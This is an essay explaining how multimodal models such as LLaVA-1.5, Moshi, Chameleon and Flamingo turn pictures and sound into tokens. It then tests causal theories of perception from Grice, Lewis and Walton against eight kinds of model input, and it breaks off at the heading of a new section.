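# Image and Audio Tokens in Multimodal Models as a Test Case for Perception

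## How pictures and sound become tokens, and why that raises a question about perception

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next item in a sequence of text from the items before it. Further training on sample conversations enables it to answer questions. A multimodal model also accepts pictures or sound. Someone can photograph a bicycle with a slipped chain, ask why it won't move, and get an answer that depends on the photograph. Before the model answers, several numerical steps convert the photograph into the same form as the words of the question. This raises the question of whether the model perceives the bicycle in some way that it does not perceive the words, or has only received another kind of text.

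As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), language models operate over a fixed vocabulary of tokens, each of which stands for a whole word or a piece of one. The network replaces every token with an embedding, a list of numbers. A given token starts with the same embedding wherever it occurs, and a step called attention then changes the embedding from layer to layer according to the tokens around it. For each token, the network computes a weighted mix of information from the others, with larger weights for the more relevant ones. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the embedding of "it" take up information from "class". The context is the whole sequence that a model can draw on when it produces its next output, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and any document the user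 has pasted in.

A text vocabulary has no entries for pixels or sound waves, so a separate network, the encoder, turns them into embeddings before the language model receives them. Engineers also call these embeddings "tokens", so a token can be a piece of text, a patch of an image or a short slice of sound. A language model that also accepts images is called a vision-language model, and one that accepts sound without a transcript is called a speech language model. The language model at the core of either is called its backbone.

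### One photograph, step by step

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because its design is simple and public. It connects an existing image encoder, CLIP, to an existing text-only language model, Vicuna, through a small network called the projector (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). It is old for this field, but researchers still experiment with it. For example, *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) uses it to test a new way of passing visual features to the language model.

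The software first converts the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, and the encoder cuts it into 24 rows of 24 square patches, or 576 in total. Each patch is 14 pixels by 14 and consists of 588 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes what an encoder of this type does next. It flattens each patch into a single row of numbers, converts the row into an embedding, and adds numbers that mark the patch's position in the picture. The embeddings then go through a stack of attention layers (24 in LLaVA-1.5's encoder), in which every patch exchanges information with every other patch. By the last layer, the embedding of a plain blue patch can therefore depend on whether the rest of the picture shows a beach or a bathroom.

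According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the encoder outputs 576 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each, and the projector converts each embedding into a list of 5,120 numbers. The projector does this to match the length of the language model's own word embeddings. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the first LLaVA, whose projector was a single matrix multiplication, H = W · Z, where Z is the encoder's output, W is a matrix of learned weights, and H is the set of embeddings that the language model receives. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network.

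The 576 embeddings then go into the sequence before the user's words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls them prefix tokens. If the question takes ten text tokens, the backbone processes 586 items, plus any standing instructions the developer has added. Attention in a language model lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The words of the question can therefore draw on the picture, but the backbone processes the picture's embeddings the same way whatever the question is. This is why Liu, Kamath and colleagues describe what the backbone stores about the image as a purely visual representation.

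Image embeddings and word embeddings have the same length and sit in the same sequence, but they get their values differently. A word's starting embedding comes from a table with one row for each item in the vocabulary, so there are only a limited number of them. The encoder and projector compute each patch's embedding afresh instead of looking it up in a table, and it can fall anywhere in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Brightening the photograph slightly, for example, changes the numbers slightly. Engineers call such embeddings continuous.

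Language also did much to shape the route from pixels to backbone. CLIP's developers trained the encoder on images paired with text, so that it would give matching pairs a high similarity score. The team behind LLaVA-1.5 then trained the projector on 558,000 image-caption pairs until Vicuna, the backbone, could reproduce the captions from the projected embeddings. They left the encoder and the backbone unchanged during this stage. A final stage used 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. Some came from the first LLaVA project, where a text-only version of GPT-4 had written conversations about photographs without seeing them, using their captions and the coordinates of the objects in them. The two training stages together took only about a day on eight graphics processors, which Liu, Li and colleagues take as a sign of how data-efficient the simple connector is. A sceptic might take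 it as a sign that the backbone has learned to read pictures as if they were captions. But a user who uploads a new photograph supplies no caption, so anything the model gets right about it that it could not have guessed from the question has to come from the pixels.

### One second of speech

Many voice assistants are cascades, in which one program transcribes the user's speech and a language model receives only the transcript. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) built Moshi, a spoken-dialogue system, to do without the transcript. Moshi takes in sound through a codec named Mimi. A codec is a program that compresses sound into a short code and can rebuild something close to the original from that code.

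According to the *Moshi* paper, Mimi receives 24,000 measurements of the sound wave per second. Successive layers shorten the signal by factors of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 2, or 1,920 in total, which leaves 12.5 frames per second. Each frame covers 80 milliseconds and consists of 512 numbers. Up to this point, the procedure resembles how LLaVA-1.5 processes a photograph.

Unlike LLaVA-1.5, Mimi then replaces the continuous numbers with entries from a codebook, a fixed numbered list of 2,048 reference patterns. It finds the entry nearest to the frame and keeps only that entry's number. A single entry would describe 80 milliseconds of a human voice very crudely, so Mimi uses eight codebooks. Seven of them work in a chain, where the first gives the nearest match and each later one codes the error left by the one before, much as a length can be given in metres, then centimetres, then millimetres. Mimi's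 designers trained the remaining codebook, which is separate from the chain, to agree with WavLM, a network that had learned the regularities of speech without transcripts. They call its entries semantic tokens because they correlate strongly with linguistic content. The entries from the other seven are acoustic tokens, which hold the fine detail that makes a voice sound natural. The designers separated the two jobs after finding that a single chain of eight could make the speech sounds distinct only by losing sound quality.

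One second of sound becomes 12.5 frames of eight tokens each, or 100 tokens. Each token is a whole number between 1 and 2,048. A second of English speech, transcribed, is about three or four text tokens.

Moshi's backbone takes one step per frame, and at each step it receives the sum of 17 embeddings: eight for the user's sound, eight for Moshi's own voice, and one for a text token from Moshi's own speech. No text token represents what the user said, so the backbone receives the user's input only through sound codes. The designers left out a transcript of the user because transcribing in real time would be difficult and because a separate speech recogniser would have defeated the purpose of the design.

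Text tokens are both discrete and linguistic, but these are evidently different properties. *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (April 2026), which describes a Hindi version of Moshi, gives some reason to think that sound divided into numbered entries does not become a sort of writing. The developers had to replace the text vocabulary with a new one of 32,000 entries and train its embeddings from scratch. They judged that Mimi already reconstructed Hindi speech well enough, so they left it unchanged and kept the audio embeddings as the starting point for further training. Moshi's text vocabulary was tied to English in a way that the codebooks were not.

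### Three ways to connect a picture to a language model

Some models, such as LLaVA-1.5, place continuous embeddings in the sequence. Chameleon, a model from Meta, instead turns pictures into discrete tokens, roughly as Mimi does with sound. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which builds on Chameleon, reports that Chameleon's image tokenizer turns a 512-by-512-pixel picture into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Those entries are part of the model's vocabulary of 65,536, alongside pieces of words. Chameleon predicts the next token whether it is text or image, so it can produce pictures as well as accept them.

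In such a model, pictures are treated more like text than they are in LLaVA-1.5. A picture becomes a string of 1,024 tokens from the same numbered list as the words. If someone typed those 1,024 numbers on a keyboard and the software passed them on unchanged, the backbone would receive exactly the same input as if they had uploaded the picture.

The two kinds of token still behave differently in training. Lin and colleagues gave their version of Chameleon separate "experts" for text and for images, which are blocks of the network that each process only some of the tokens. With four experts for each kind, the model needed 5.2 times less computation than a comparable model without experts to reach the same prediction error on images, and 2.6 times less on text. With eight experts that served both kinds of token, the figures were 2.8 for images and 3 for text. This difference in training efficiency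 indicates that image and text tokens follow different statistical patterns even when they share a vocabulary. One could expect the same of English and computer code, so the result does little to show that one kind of token is perceptual.

Flamingo, a family of models from DeepMind, takes in images through new layers inserted between the existing layers of a trained language model (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022, *Flamingo*). Attention compares a query, computed from one position, with keys computed from other positions, and then mixes the values that go with the best-matching keys. In Flamingo's added layers, the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image, an arrangement known as cross-attention. An intermediate module first condenses every image or video, whatever its size, to 64 embeddings. Alayrac and colleagues call these embeddings visual tokens, but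 they never enter the language model's input sequence, which has only a short tag where the image appeared.

Each added layer in Flamingo also has a gate, which multiplies the layer's output by tanh(α), where α is a learned number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) is zero, the model initially produces the same output as the text-only model. The gates open gradually during training. Although this design separates the language model from its visual input very clearly, Flamingo can answer questions about photographs, as LLaVA-1.5 does.

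If a picture had to occupy places in the sequence to count as perceptual input, LLaVA-1.5's pictures might qualify and Flamingo's could not, although both models may give the same answer about the same photograph. Whether a picture occupies places in the sequence seems to be an engineering choice. For the question about perception, it is safer to ask how the visual input affects the model's output than where engineers have put it.

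### What frontier developers disclose

Far less is public about the models most people use, but developers do publish token counts, because customers pay by the token. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 1,024 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, then multiplies the number of patches by 1.2 to get 1,229 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models use one visual token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels, up to 4,784 tokens per image in Claude 4.7 and later models. Google's *Media resolution* page lists a default of about 1,120 tokens per image in Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, and 25 tokens per second of audio. Google's *Understand and count tokens* page lists 32 tokens per second of audio, perhaps because it describes a different generation of models.

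These are price lists, and they may not reflect the models' architecture. Because OpenAI applies a multiplier of 1.2, a billed token need not correspond to one embedding inside the model. Neither OpenAI in its calculator nor Anthropic in its guide describes the encoder or says whether the image tokens are continuous or discrete. The token counts don't settle the question, because a grid of patches would fit LLaVA-1.5's design, but Chameleon's 1,024 tokens would also form a 32-by-32 grid. Outsiders can test how GPT, Claude or Gemini models behave when an image is changed or removed. To measure what happens to the image inside a model, they depend on open models such as LLaVA and on the reasonable assumption that the closed models work similarly.

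### What the question is

Engineers have used the vocabulary of perception with some hesitation. Alayrac and colleagues put "perceive" in quotation marks when they wrote that Flamingo's encoder can perceive visual scenes, and Liu, Li and colleagues did the same with "see" when they explained why they had raised the image resolution for LLaVA-1.5. A recent survey, *From Structure to Synergy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses "perception" without quotation marks. It defines perception in multimodal models as the ability to "extract, localize, and reason about structured semantic information from raw visual signals", and treats it as analogous to innate human perception. The survey includes only methods whose input contains at least one natural image or video clip. This is a sensible way to limit a survey, but it leaves text outside perception from the start, and the survey gives no reason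 why a picture should count and a paragraph should not.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook, goes to the other extreme and defines a percept as whatever an agent's sensors deliver at a given moment. For a software agent, sensory inputs include keystrokes, file contents and network packets. This broad definition suits the book's purpose, which is to describe any agent as something that turns a history of percepts into actions. But it makes everything in a language model's context a percept, including typed questions, photographs, spreadsheets and code. If image tokens involve perception in a way that text tokens don't, we need a narrower sense of perception to describe the difference.

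Philosophers and psychologists who try to define perception usually start by distinguishing the distal object from the proximal signal. The distal object is the thing in the world that someone perceives, such as a mug on a desk. The proximal signal is what reaches the sensor from that object, such as the light that enters an eye or a camera. Perceiving the mug means getting from the signal to the mug itself. The signal can change while the object stays the same, as it does at every step when someone walks around the desk. The signal may also hardly change when the object is gone, for instance if a good photograph replaces the mug and the viewer looks at it from the right spot with one eye closed.

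In a multimodal model, the path from the distal object to the signal can have many stages. Light from a mug falls on a camera chip, a phone compresses the result into a file, software resizes the image, and an encoder turns it into embeddings. For text, it is less clear what the distal object would be. When a user types "there is a mug on my desk", the candidates include the mug, the user's belief about the mug, and the sentence itself.

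There are three obvious proposals for what might make an input perceptual where ordinary text is not:

- Causal origin: an input is perceptual if the thing it is about produced it, through a chain of causes of the right kind.
- Sensory richness: an input is perceptual if it keeps the dense, finely graded detail of a sensory signal, which a description would leave out.
- Present-tense timing: an input is perceptual if the thing is acting on the system now, so that a change in the thing would change the input.

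None of the three mentions consciousness. Perception here means a way of taking in the world, and one can ask whether a model has it without supposing that there is anything it is like to be the model. Someone could consistently hold that a vision-language model perceives the mug but experiences nothing.

### Eight test inputs

In the most familiar case, a person looking at a mug, all three marks are present, so we can't tell from it which of them matters. Multimodal models accept inputs that have some of the marks without the others, and we use eight such inputs as test cases.

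1. **A live camera frame.** A camera points at a desk, and the software passes a frame to the model a moment after capturing it.
2. **A photograph from 1930, uploaded today.** Light from a street once marked a film, somebody later scanned the print, and the file reaches the model now. The street may no longer exist.
3. **A picture made by an image generator.** It shows a street in the style of 1930, and no street ever reflected the light in it.
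4. **A page of text supplied as a picture.** The encoder cuts the page into patches as it would a landscape. The same words, if someone typed them, would enter as text tokens.
5. **Live speech from a microphone.** A speech language model such as Moshi receives the sound codes directly, with no transcript of the speaker.
6. **A live automatic transcript of that speech.** The speaker and the words are the same, and the delay is short. A cascade gives its language model this input, from which the speech recogniser has removed the voice.
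7. **A thermometer reading inserted as text.** A sensor measures the air in a room, and a program writes "21.5 °C" into the context every minute. Nobody reads the thermometer or types the number.
8. **A person's typed description of what is in front of them now.** "There's a red mug on the desk, about half full." The sentence depends on the desk as it is at this moment, by way of somebody's eyes and their choice of words.

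The camera frame and the typed description could both be of the same desk at the same moment. The 1930 photograph and the generated picture raise a different difficulty, because the model may be unable to tell them apart. Anthropic warns that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated, and Claude receives none of the metadata in an image file, such as the date or the make of the camera. In a system like LLaVA-1.5, the encoder and projector compute their output only from the pixels. If the generated picture matched the scanned photograph pixel for pixel, all 576 embeddings would match as well. Anything that made one input perceptual and the other not would then have to lie outside the model, in the history of the file.

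## Causal origin as the mark of perception

Causal origin would separate the 1930 photograph from the generated picture even if their pixels matched. Philosophers have used causal origin for decades to distinguish perceiving from not perceiving in human beings, because a person can have an accurate experience of a thing without perceiving it. This criterion may seem odd because it depends on something the perceiver can't detect.

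### Why an accurate experience is not enough

Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, imagines someone facing a shelf with a clock on it. It looks to them as if a clock is there, but an expert is stimulating their brain to produce that impression, which would continue unchanged if somebody took the clock away. Grice thinks we would deny that the person sees the clock, because it plays no part in how things look to them. In his other example, someone seems to see a pillar at a certain distance, and a pillar is there, but a mirror hides it and reflects a similar pillar from somewhere else. The person sees the reflected pillar, apparently because only that one affects how things look to them.

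So the object has to be a cause of the experience. That isn't enough, since the sun and the viewer's own eyes are also causes, and the viewer doesn't normally see either. Grice considers the philosopher H. H. Price's suggestion that we may perceive only those causes whose changes would alter just part of what we see. This would include the clock but exclude the sun and the eyes, since a change in either would alter everything the viewer sees. In reply, Grice imagines a dark night on which a separate torch lights each of several objects. Changing one torch would change how only one object looks, but the viewer wouldn't see the torch if it were hidden.

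Grice's own solution is to point to clear examples, such as the way a hand in good light makes it look as if there is a hand, and to require causation of the same kind, which scientists can then identify. He sees nothing absurd in an everyday concept that contains "a blank space to be filled in by the specialist", and he suggests that if we met a creature with peculiar sense organs, we might want a specialist to compare them with the human eye. This helps little with LLaVA-1.5, because specialists can already list every operation between the pixels and the backbone, and we still have to decide which similarities to an eye matter.

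Philosophers call causal routes of the wrong kind deviant causal chains. Lewis (1980) gives several examples in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*. In one, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that give him the experience of a particular landscape whenever a light meter on his head registers enough light. By chance, that exact landscape lies in front of him and is bright enough to trigger the meter. The landscape causes an experience that matches it, but the man doesn't see it.

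Lewis argues that a person can see without the normal route through a working eye. His example is a prosthetic eye, which he describes as a small television camera, a computer and an array of electrodes in the brain. He thinks that blind people who receive good ones will see, and that there is no need to limit how such a device works. The device also doesn't have to work reliably. If a loose wire makes it fail most of the time, its wearer still sees whenever the wire makes contact.

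What the man with the light meter lacks, according to Lewis, is the right pattern of counterfactual dependence, which means a pattern in what would have happened if the scene had been different. A different landscape of the same brightness would have given him the same experience. Lewis requires a large class of possible scenes, divided into many groups that don't overlap, such that:

1. any scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it, and
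2. any two scenes from different groups would cause different experiences.

The second condition is needed to exclude cases of total darkness. In a pitch-dark room, a person's experience correctly matches the scene whether the room contains a piano or a tiger, but they can't tell which. Both conditions hold by degrees, depending on how large the class is, how many groups it has and how close the match is. Lewis therefore accepts that rudimentary artificial vision will give borderline cases.

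Suppose someone's eyes work normally, but a "censor" stands ready to produce the same experience if the scene were any different. The scene happens to be the right one, so the censor does nothing. Lewis also accepts the awkward conclusion that this person doesn't see, although he admits that the case closely resembles genuine seeing. Someone who gives more weight to the actual causal route from the object to the experience could reasonably disagree.

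A modern version makes Lewis's answer more attractive. A security system sends camera frames of a hallway to a vision-language model, and software would substitute a stored frame of the empty hallway if anybody appeared. When the hallway is empty, the software does nothing, a genuine frame reaches the model, and the model correctly reports that nobody is there. But the report would have been the same if a burglar had been in the hallway, so it would be strange to say that the model was keeping watch.

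### What replaces experience in a model

Grice writes about sense-impressions and Lewis about visual experience, and we can't assume that a model has either. But Lewis gives us most of what we need for a substitute, because he defines visual experience by its causal role. This experience depends on the scene, and the subject's beliefs about the scene depend partly on the experience. Its content is roughly whatever it tends to make people believe. An experience can therefore match a scene without resembling it, and a list of 5,120 numbers could too.

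Lewis also mentions people with blindsight, who deny having any visual experience but pick up information about the scene as if they had it. He finds it unclear whether someone could see without visual experience, so he presents his conditions only as sufficient for seeing. A model with no experience would be one of the cases he left undecided, so anyone who applies his theory to a model is extending it.

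The natural way to extend Lewis's account to a model is to look for an internal state that varies with the scene as he describes and that controls what the model says or does about the scene. Without the second condition, a camera's memory card would count as perceiving, since the file on it varies with the scene in millions of ways. The embeddings from an image encoder easily meet the first condition, but whether they meet the second depends on how the backbone uses them.

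Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a banana and asks what colour it is, and the model answers "yellow" only because bananas usually are. The answer may be correct, but this banana's colour had no effect on it. Similarly, in one of Lewis's examples, a man hallucinates at random while a computer predicts his hallucinations from his brain states and shows matching scenes on a screen in front of him. His experience always matches the screen, but only because the same earlier brain states produced both. Likewise, this banana's colour and the model's answer both trace back to what bananas are generally like. Experiments would have to show how often models answer this way. To see what causal origin could contribute at best, let's assume for now that the backbone does use its input.

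On that assumption, a live camera frame of a desk meets Lewis's conditions, since a different mug would have produced different embeddings and a different answer. But a typed description of the desk meets them too. If the mug had been blue, the user would have typed "blue", and the model would have answered accordingly. People would also describe many other possible desks differently. The dependence is coarser than with the camera, but Lewis's conditions can be met to different degrees. If causal origin separates pictures from text, the difference must lie in the route from the desk to the model.

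### Photographs and other people's beliefs

Walton (1984), in *Transparent Pictures*, proposes that the difference lies in the causal route. His most famous claim is that we literally see people who died long ago when we look at photographs of them. *On Pictorially Mediated Mind-Object Relations* (Pepp) explains that Walton supports this by starting from the common view that we see things through windows, glasses and mirrors, and asking why we don't also see them through closed-circuit television, live broadcasts, recordings and still photographs. Anyone who accepts the earlier cases but rejects later ones has to find a requirement for seeing that only the earlier ones meet.

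Walton does not extend this view to paintings and drawings. A painting may depend on the scene, but it does so because the painter believed the scene looked a certain way and intended to show it that way, whereas objects cause photographs "in a purely mechanical manner". He later found the word "mechanical" unclear and restated the idea. According to Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, the restated idea is that photographs depend on the objects in them even if we hold fixed the beliefs and other mental states of the photographer and everybody else.

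We can test for perception by keeping everyone's beliefs the same, changing the scene, and checking whether the input changes. Someone who wrongly believes that a mug is empty and photographs it from above gets a picture with tea in it, but if they type a description, it will mention an empty mug. Even a careful observer will describe many slightly different amounts of tea as "about half full", though photographs of them would look slightly different.

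Magnus cites the philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor's point that a photograph can teach its viewer something the photographer didn't know, whereas a painting can only pass on what the painter knew. Similarly, a user who uploads a photograph of a bicycle may learn from the model that the brake cable is frayed. If the user had typed a description without noticing the damage, the model could at best have guessed at the problem from other clues.

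Walton's condition seems to separate image tokens from text, even though people's beliefs influenced the training of models such as LLaVA-1.5. Its encoder learned from images paired with text, and its projector learned from captions as well. These beliefs helped to build the mechanism, but they play no further part when it processes a new photograph. If the trained encoder and everyone's beliefs are held fixed, a redder mug in the photograph still produces a different embedding. Magnus makes a similar point about image generators, whose pictures depend on their engineers' beliefs about algorithms and data sets but not on their beliefs about the people shown.

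A more serious objection is that beliefs in the chain may not matter at all. Yetter-Chappell (2017), in *Seeing through eyes, mirrors, shadows and pictures*, argues that we can see through some paintings too. Pepp reports that Yetter-Chappell and Gregory Currie both argue that if we accept that people could see with elaborate artificial eyes, it is unclear why such a device shouldn't draw on information from somebody's beliefs, provided the whole process is reasonably reliable. Lewis had considered prosthetic eyes with parts that cooperate because they want to. He found these cases less convincing than others, but still convincing enough. Pepp's preliminary conclusion is that our links to a tree through a window, a photograph and a painting are not importantly different in kind.

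If these critics are right, a reliable person who types what is on the desk could serve as part of a model's artificial eye, and a good deal of ordinary text would count as perceptual. Walton can answer that he has still found a real difference, whatever we call it. He suggested that people who dislike his use of "see" could say "in contact with" instead, a term he was willing to apply to fossils and footprints. The frayed cable example shows why the difference matters. But the difference is whether an input has passed through somebody's beliefs, and that may not always separate pictures from text.

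### Where the viewer is

Other critics think Walton counts too much as seeing. According to Currie and Noël Carroll, we don't literally see a thing unless we know roughly where it is in relation to us, and photographs don't tell us that. Walton replied with the example of someone who sees a carnation through a long series of mirrors. The viewer has no idea which direction the flower is in, but surely sees it. Moon adds the example of a boy who sees a fish in a creek without realising that it is deeper than it looks.

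Cohen and Meskin (2004), in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, accept that the viewer needn't believe anything about where the object is, but propose that the process behind the experience must carry information about the object's location relative to the viewer. Mirrors meet this requirement even when they confuse people, because moving the carnation would change the image. Photographs don't meet it, because when someone walks across the room with a photograph of their grandmother, her location relative to them changes but the picture stays the same. Cohen and Meskin call photographs "spatially agnostic informants" because they carry information about how a thing looks without carrying information about where it is relative to the viewer. They consider this part of what makes photographs useful, since we often want to know how something looks when we can't see it.

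Their condition also excludes live video. They imagine a camera connected by cable to a single monitor that never moves. The picture may always correlate with a particular distance between the viewer and the scene, but it wouldn't change if somebody used a longer cable and moved the monitor twenty feet. The same reasoning seems to exclude a camera that sends frames to a model in a distant data centre, since the model would receive the same frames if the computation were moved to another continent.

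However, this assumes that the model is where its processors are. Yetter-Chappell describes a patient whose artificial eyes sit outside the skull and send signals to the brain wirelessly. One night a friend steals the eyes and leaves them on the friend's own kitchen table, and the patient wakes up seeing somebody else's house, with no idea where it is relative to their body. It would be hard to argue that the patient had gone blind, since they can still tell where things are relative to the eyes. Similarly, a frame from a robot's camera shows whether a mug is to the left or right of the camera. If the camera belongs to the robot as an eye belongs to a person, this may be all the information about location that perception needs.

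*Transparency and sensorimotor contingencies* defends a weaker condition, that the viewer must be able to move in at least one way that would continuously change their view of the object. A system that could turn its own camera might satisfy this. No movement by a model or a user would reveal the back of a mug in an uploaded photograph.

These conditions may well improve the account of seeing, but they don't separate images from text. An uploaded photograph would fail them, as would a typed description. The important boundary would then be between input from a camera that a system uses as an eye and nearly everything else in its context.

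### A thermometer that writes text

The hardest case for Walton's condition is text that nobody wrote. Engineers can connect a temperature sensor to a program that inserts a reading, such as "21.5 °C", into a model's context once a minute. Somebody designed the program and chose the units, but the reading can be right without anybody believing anything about the air in the room. If the air warms up while everyone's beliefs stay the same, the text still changes.

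Cohen and Meskin use a thermometer to explain what it is to carry information, an idea they take from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about its own room because the room is much more likely to be at 72°F if the thermometer gives that reading than if it doesn't, and because a different temperature would have produced a different reading. It carries no information about a second, unconnected room that also happens to be at 72°F. This is true whether the thermometer has a dial or prints words.

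Lewis's conditions also hold, within limits. A sensor that works from 0 to 40 degrees in steps of a tenth of a degree can give 401 readings, each of which matches a different group of possible rooms. It can't distinguish rooms that differ only in their furniture, so it provides far less information about a room than a camera does, though far more than the blind man's light meter, which has only two settings.

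*Looking Again through Photographs*, by Walton, summarises a related objection from Edwin Martin. Earthquakes cause seismograph traces, and feet cause footprints, as mechanically as scenes cause photographs, but nobody sees an earthquake by looking at its trace. According to Magnus, Walton's original paper had already described a similar case with words, in which a machine detects light from a scene and prints a description of it. No one's beliefs come between the scene and the printout, but Walton thought it obvious that someone who reads the printout doesn't see the scene.

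He therefore added the requirement that, in genuine seeing, the things that are easy to confuse really resemble each other. Readers of a description may confuse a house with a hearse because the words are alike, while people who look at a house or a picture of one are more likely to confuse it with a barn.

This requirement does exclude the thermometer text for a human reader. Someone who misreads a column of mercury will usually be wrong by a degree or so, whereas overlooking the decimal point in "21.5" gives 215. The case is less clear for a language model, which normally receives words as tokens rather than as rows of letters. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that people use in similar ways, so a model might be more likely to confuse "house" with "barn" than with "hearse", which is the pattern that Walton associated with seeing. But the software may split "21.5" into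 several tokens, and a mistake about one of them can change the value greatly. So a requirement that works well for people may exclude only some of the text that a model receives.

Dretske offers another way to resist the thermometer case. He distinguishes seeing an object from learning a fact about it by looking at something else. A driver who looks at the fuel gauge can see that the tank is nearly empty without seeing the tank. Likewise, one could say that a model learns from "21.5 °C" that the room is warm but doesn't perceive the room's warmth.

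For the driver, this is clearly right. The driver sees the gauge and has to know what the needle's position means. It is less clear what corresponds to the gauge in a model. The reading might be like a gauge, which the model takes in first and then interprets using what it has learned about degrees Celsius. Or it might be like the signal in a nerve from the skin, which carries information about temperature although nobody perceives the signal itself. One reason to compare the reading to a gauge is that the model had to learn the convention that gives "21.5 °C" its meaning. But LLaVA-1.5's projector also had to learn, from captioned pictures, how to turn the encoder's output into something the backbone could use.

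The comparison doesn't separate pictures from text either. Suppose a user photographs a thermometer and asks how warm the room is. Although the input consists of image tokens, the model perceives at most the thermometer, and it learns the temperature just as the driver learns about the fuel.

We can also design text that meets Cohen and Meskin's condition. For example, a program could use a distance sensor on a wheeled robot's bumper to write "obstacle 40 cm ahead" into the context of the language model that steers the robot. The sentence carries information about where the obstacle is in relation to the robot, and it changes when either of them moves. It also doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the obstacle. A photograph from 1930 doesn't carry information about where its subject is in relation to the viewer, so anyone who requires both conditions has to rank this line of text above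 the photograph.

### Pictures with no scene behind them

An image generator raises the opposite problem, because it produces image tokens without a depicted scene among their causes. Magnus found that Walton's condition does not easily exclude generated pictures. He asked a version of Stable Diffusion for a historically accurate portrait of Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat and used the first result. The face was roughly Lincoln's, and Magnus's own beliefs about Lincoln's appearance had played no role in it. It depended on Lincoln himself, since photographs of him were in the training data. Magnus argues that if Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the nose in the portrait would probably have looked different.

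Magnus uses Walton's requirement about mistakes to argue that a generated portrait is not on a par with a photograph. When he misspelled Lincoln's name as "Ehbruham Lynkon", the generated image no longer looked much like Lincoln. In an earlier blog post, *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx* (2022), he had asked another generator, Midjourney, for "karl marks" and received a street scene and a jar of ointment, among other things. Misspelling Marx's name would not change what a camera pointed at him records.

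This distinction is fragile. A generator that corrected its users' spelling would make fewer such mistakes, but its pictures would be no closer to photographs. Grice and Lewis suggest a simpler answer for a picture of a street in the style of 1930. Thousands of real streets may have influenced the picture slightly through the training data, but none of them is the street it shows. Like Grice's hidden torches, they contribute to the result without anyone perceiving them. The Lincoln portrait is closer to a borderline case because it depends on one man's face, though not on his hat or on any occasion when he sat for it.

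Some models also produce image tokens. Chameleon generates a picture by choosing 1,024 entries, one after another, from the same codebook that it uses for uploaded pictures, and the chosen entries remain in the context while it continues. In principle, they could be exactly the entries that a camera image would have yielded. But they come from the earlier context and a series of random draws, and they would have been the same whatever was in front of any camera, so the closest human comparison is a hallucination.

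At every step, Moshi has eight tokens for the user's sound and eight for its own voice. Only the user's eight come from the microphone. If the microphone picks up Moshi's voice from a loudspeaker, the user's tokens also encode that voice, much as people hear themselves talk.

The case is harder when a user uploads a photograph of a red mug and asks a model like Chameleon to redraw it. The tokens the model generates then depend on a real mug, since a blue mug would have led to a blue drawing. Walton counts a person's hand-drawn copy of a photograph as a handmade picture, because the copyist's beliefs guide it. Whether he should say the same of the model's drawing depends on whether the model has beliefs. If it has none, the drawing is as mechanical as a photocopy, only less accurate. The same question arises for any causal chain that includes a captioning model or a speech recogniser, so applying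 Walton's condition fully to AI systems requires a view about which of them have beliefs.

### The eight test inputs

To apply the condition to the test inputs, we have to say which thing in the world we are asking about. For example, a picture of a page depends mechanically on the page, but if a person wrote the page, the picture depends on the page's subject matter only through the writer's beliefs. The table assumes that the software in the causal chain has no beliefs.

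| Input | Form | Thing in the world | Would the input change with it if everyone's beliefs stayed the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live camera frame | Image | The desk | Yes |
| Photograph from 1930 | Image | The street as it was | Yes |
| Generated picture | Image | The street it shows | No, there is no such street |
| Page supplied as a picture | Image | The page | Yes |
| | | What the page is about | No, if a person wrote it |
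| Live speech | Sound | The speaker's voice | Yes |
| | | What the speaker is describing | No |
| Live transcript | Text | The spoken words | Yes |
| | | What the speaker is describing | No |
| Thermometer reading | Text | The air in the room | Yes |
| Typed description | Text | The desk | No |

On Walton's view, the photograph from 1930 passes the causal test for perception even after scanning, because each step from the street to the file is mechanical. Lewis's account is less helpful here, because his conditions concern the scene before the eyes and he set aside cases in which a scene somewhere else causes the matching experience.

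Causal origin doesn't distinguish live speech from its transcript, although the model receives one as sound codes and the other as text. Even Walton's requirement about mistakes doesn't separate them. A speech recogniser that writes "hearse" for "house" makes the kind of mistake the requirement expects of a listener, since the two words sound alike. The transcript does carry less detail, because it leaves out the voice.

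The answer for the typed description would change if we asked about the typing instead of the desk. If the user's finger slips, the typo appears in the model's context whatever the user believes. In that sense, all typed text depends mechanically on somebody's keystrokes. The philosopher Ruth Millikan goes further and argues that understanding what people tell us can itself be a way of perceiving the world.

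Causal origin therefore does not separate images from text. The camera frame and the thermometer reading meet Walton's condition, while the generated picture and the typed description do not. The condition matters to anyone who relies on a model's answers because it identifies inputs that could reveal a fact nobody had noticed. It gives no reason to treat a picture as perceptual just because it is a picture. To exclude his machine's printout, Walton had to appeal to the confusions that words tend to produce, which depend on how a description is put together, regardless of what caused it.

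## The case that text is already perceptual input

A typed description of a desk fails Walton's test because it depends on the writer's beliefs about the desk. Some philosophers think perception can depend on another person's beliefs in this way, and a few argue that text is perceptual input, or close to it, even for a language model that has never received a picture. If they are right, a camera gives such a model a second way of taking in the world.

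### Text as a signal

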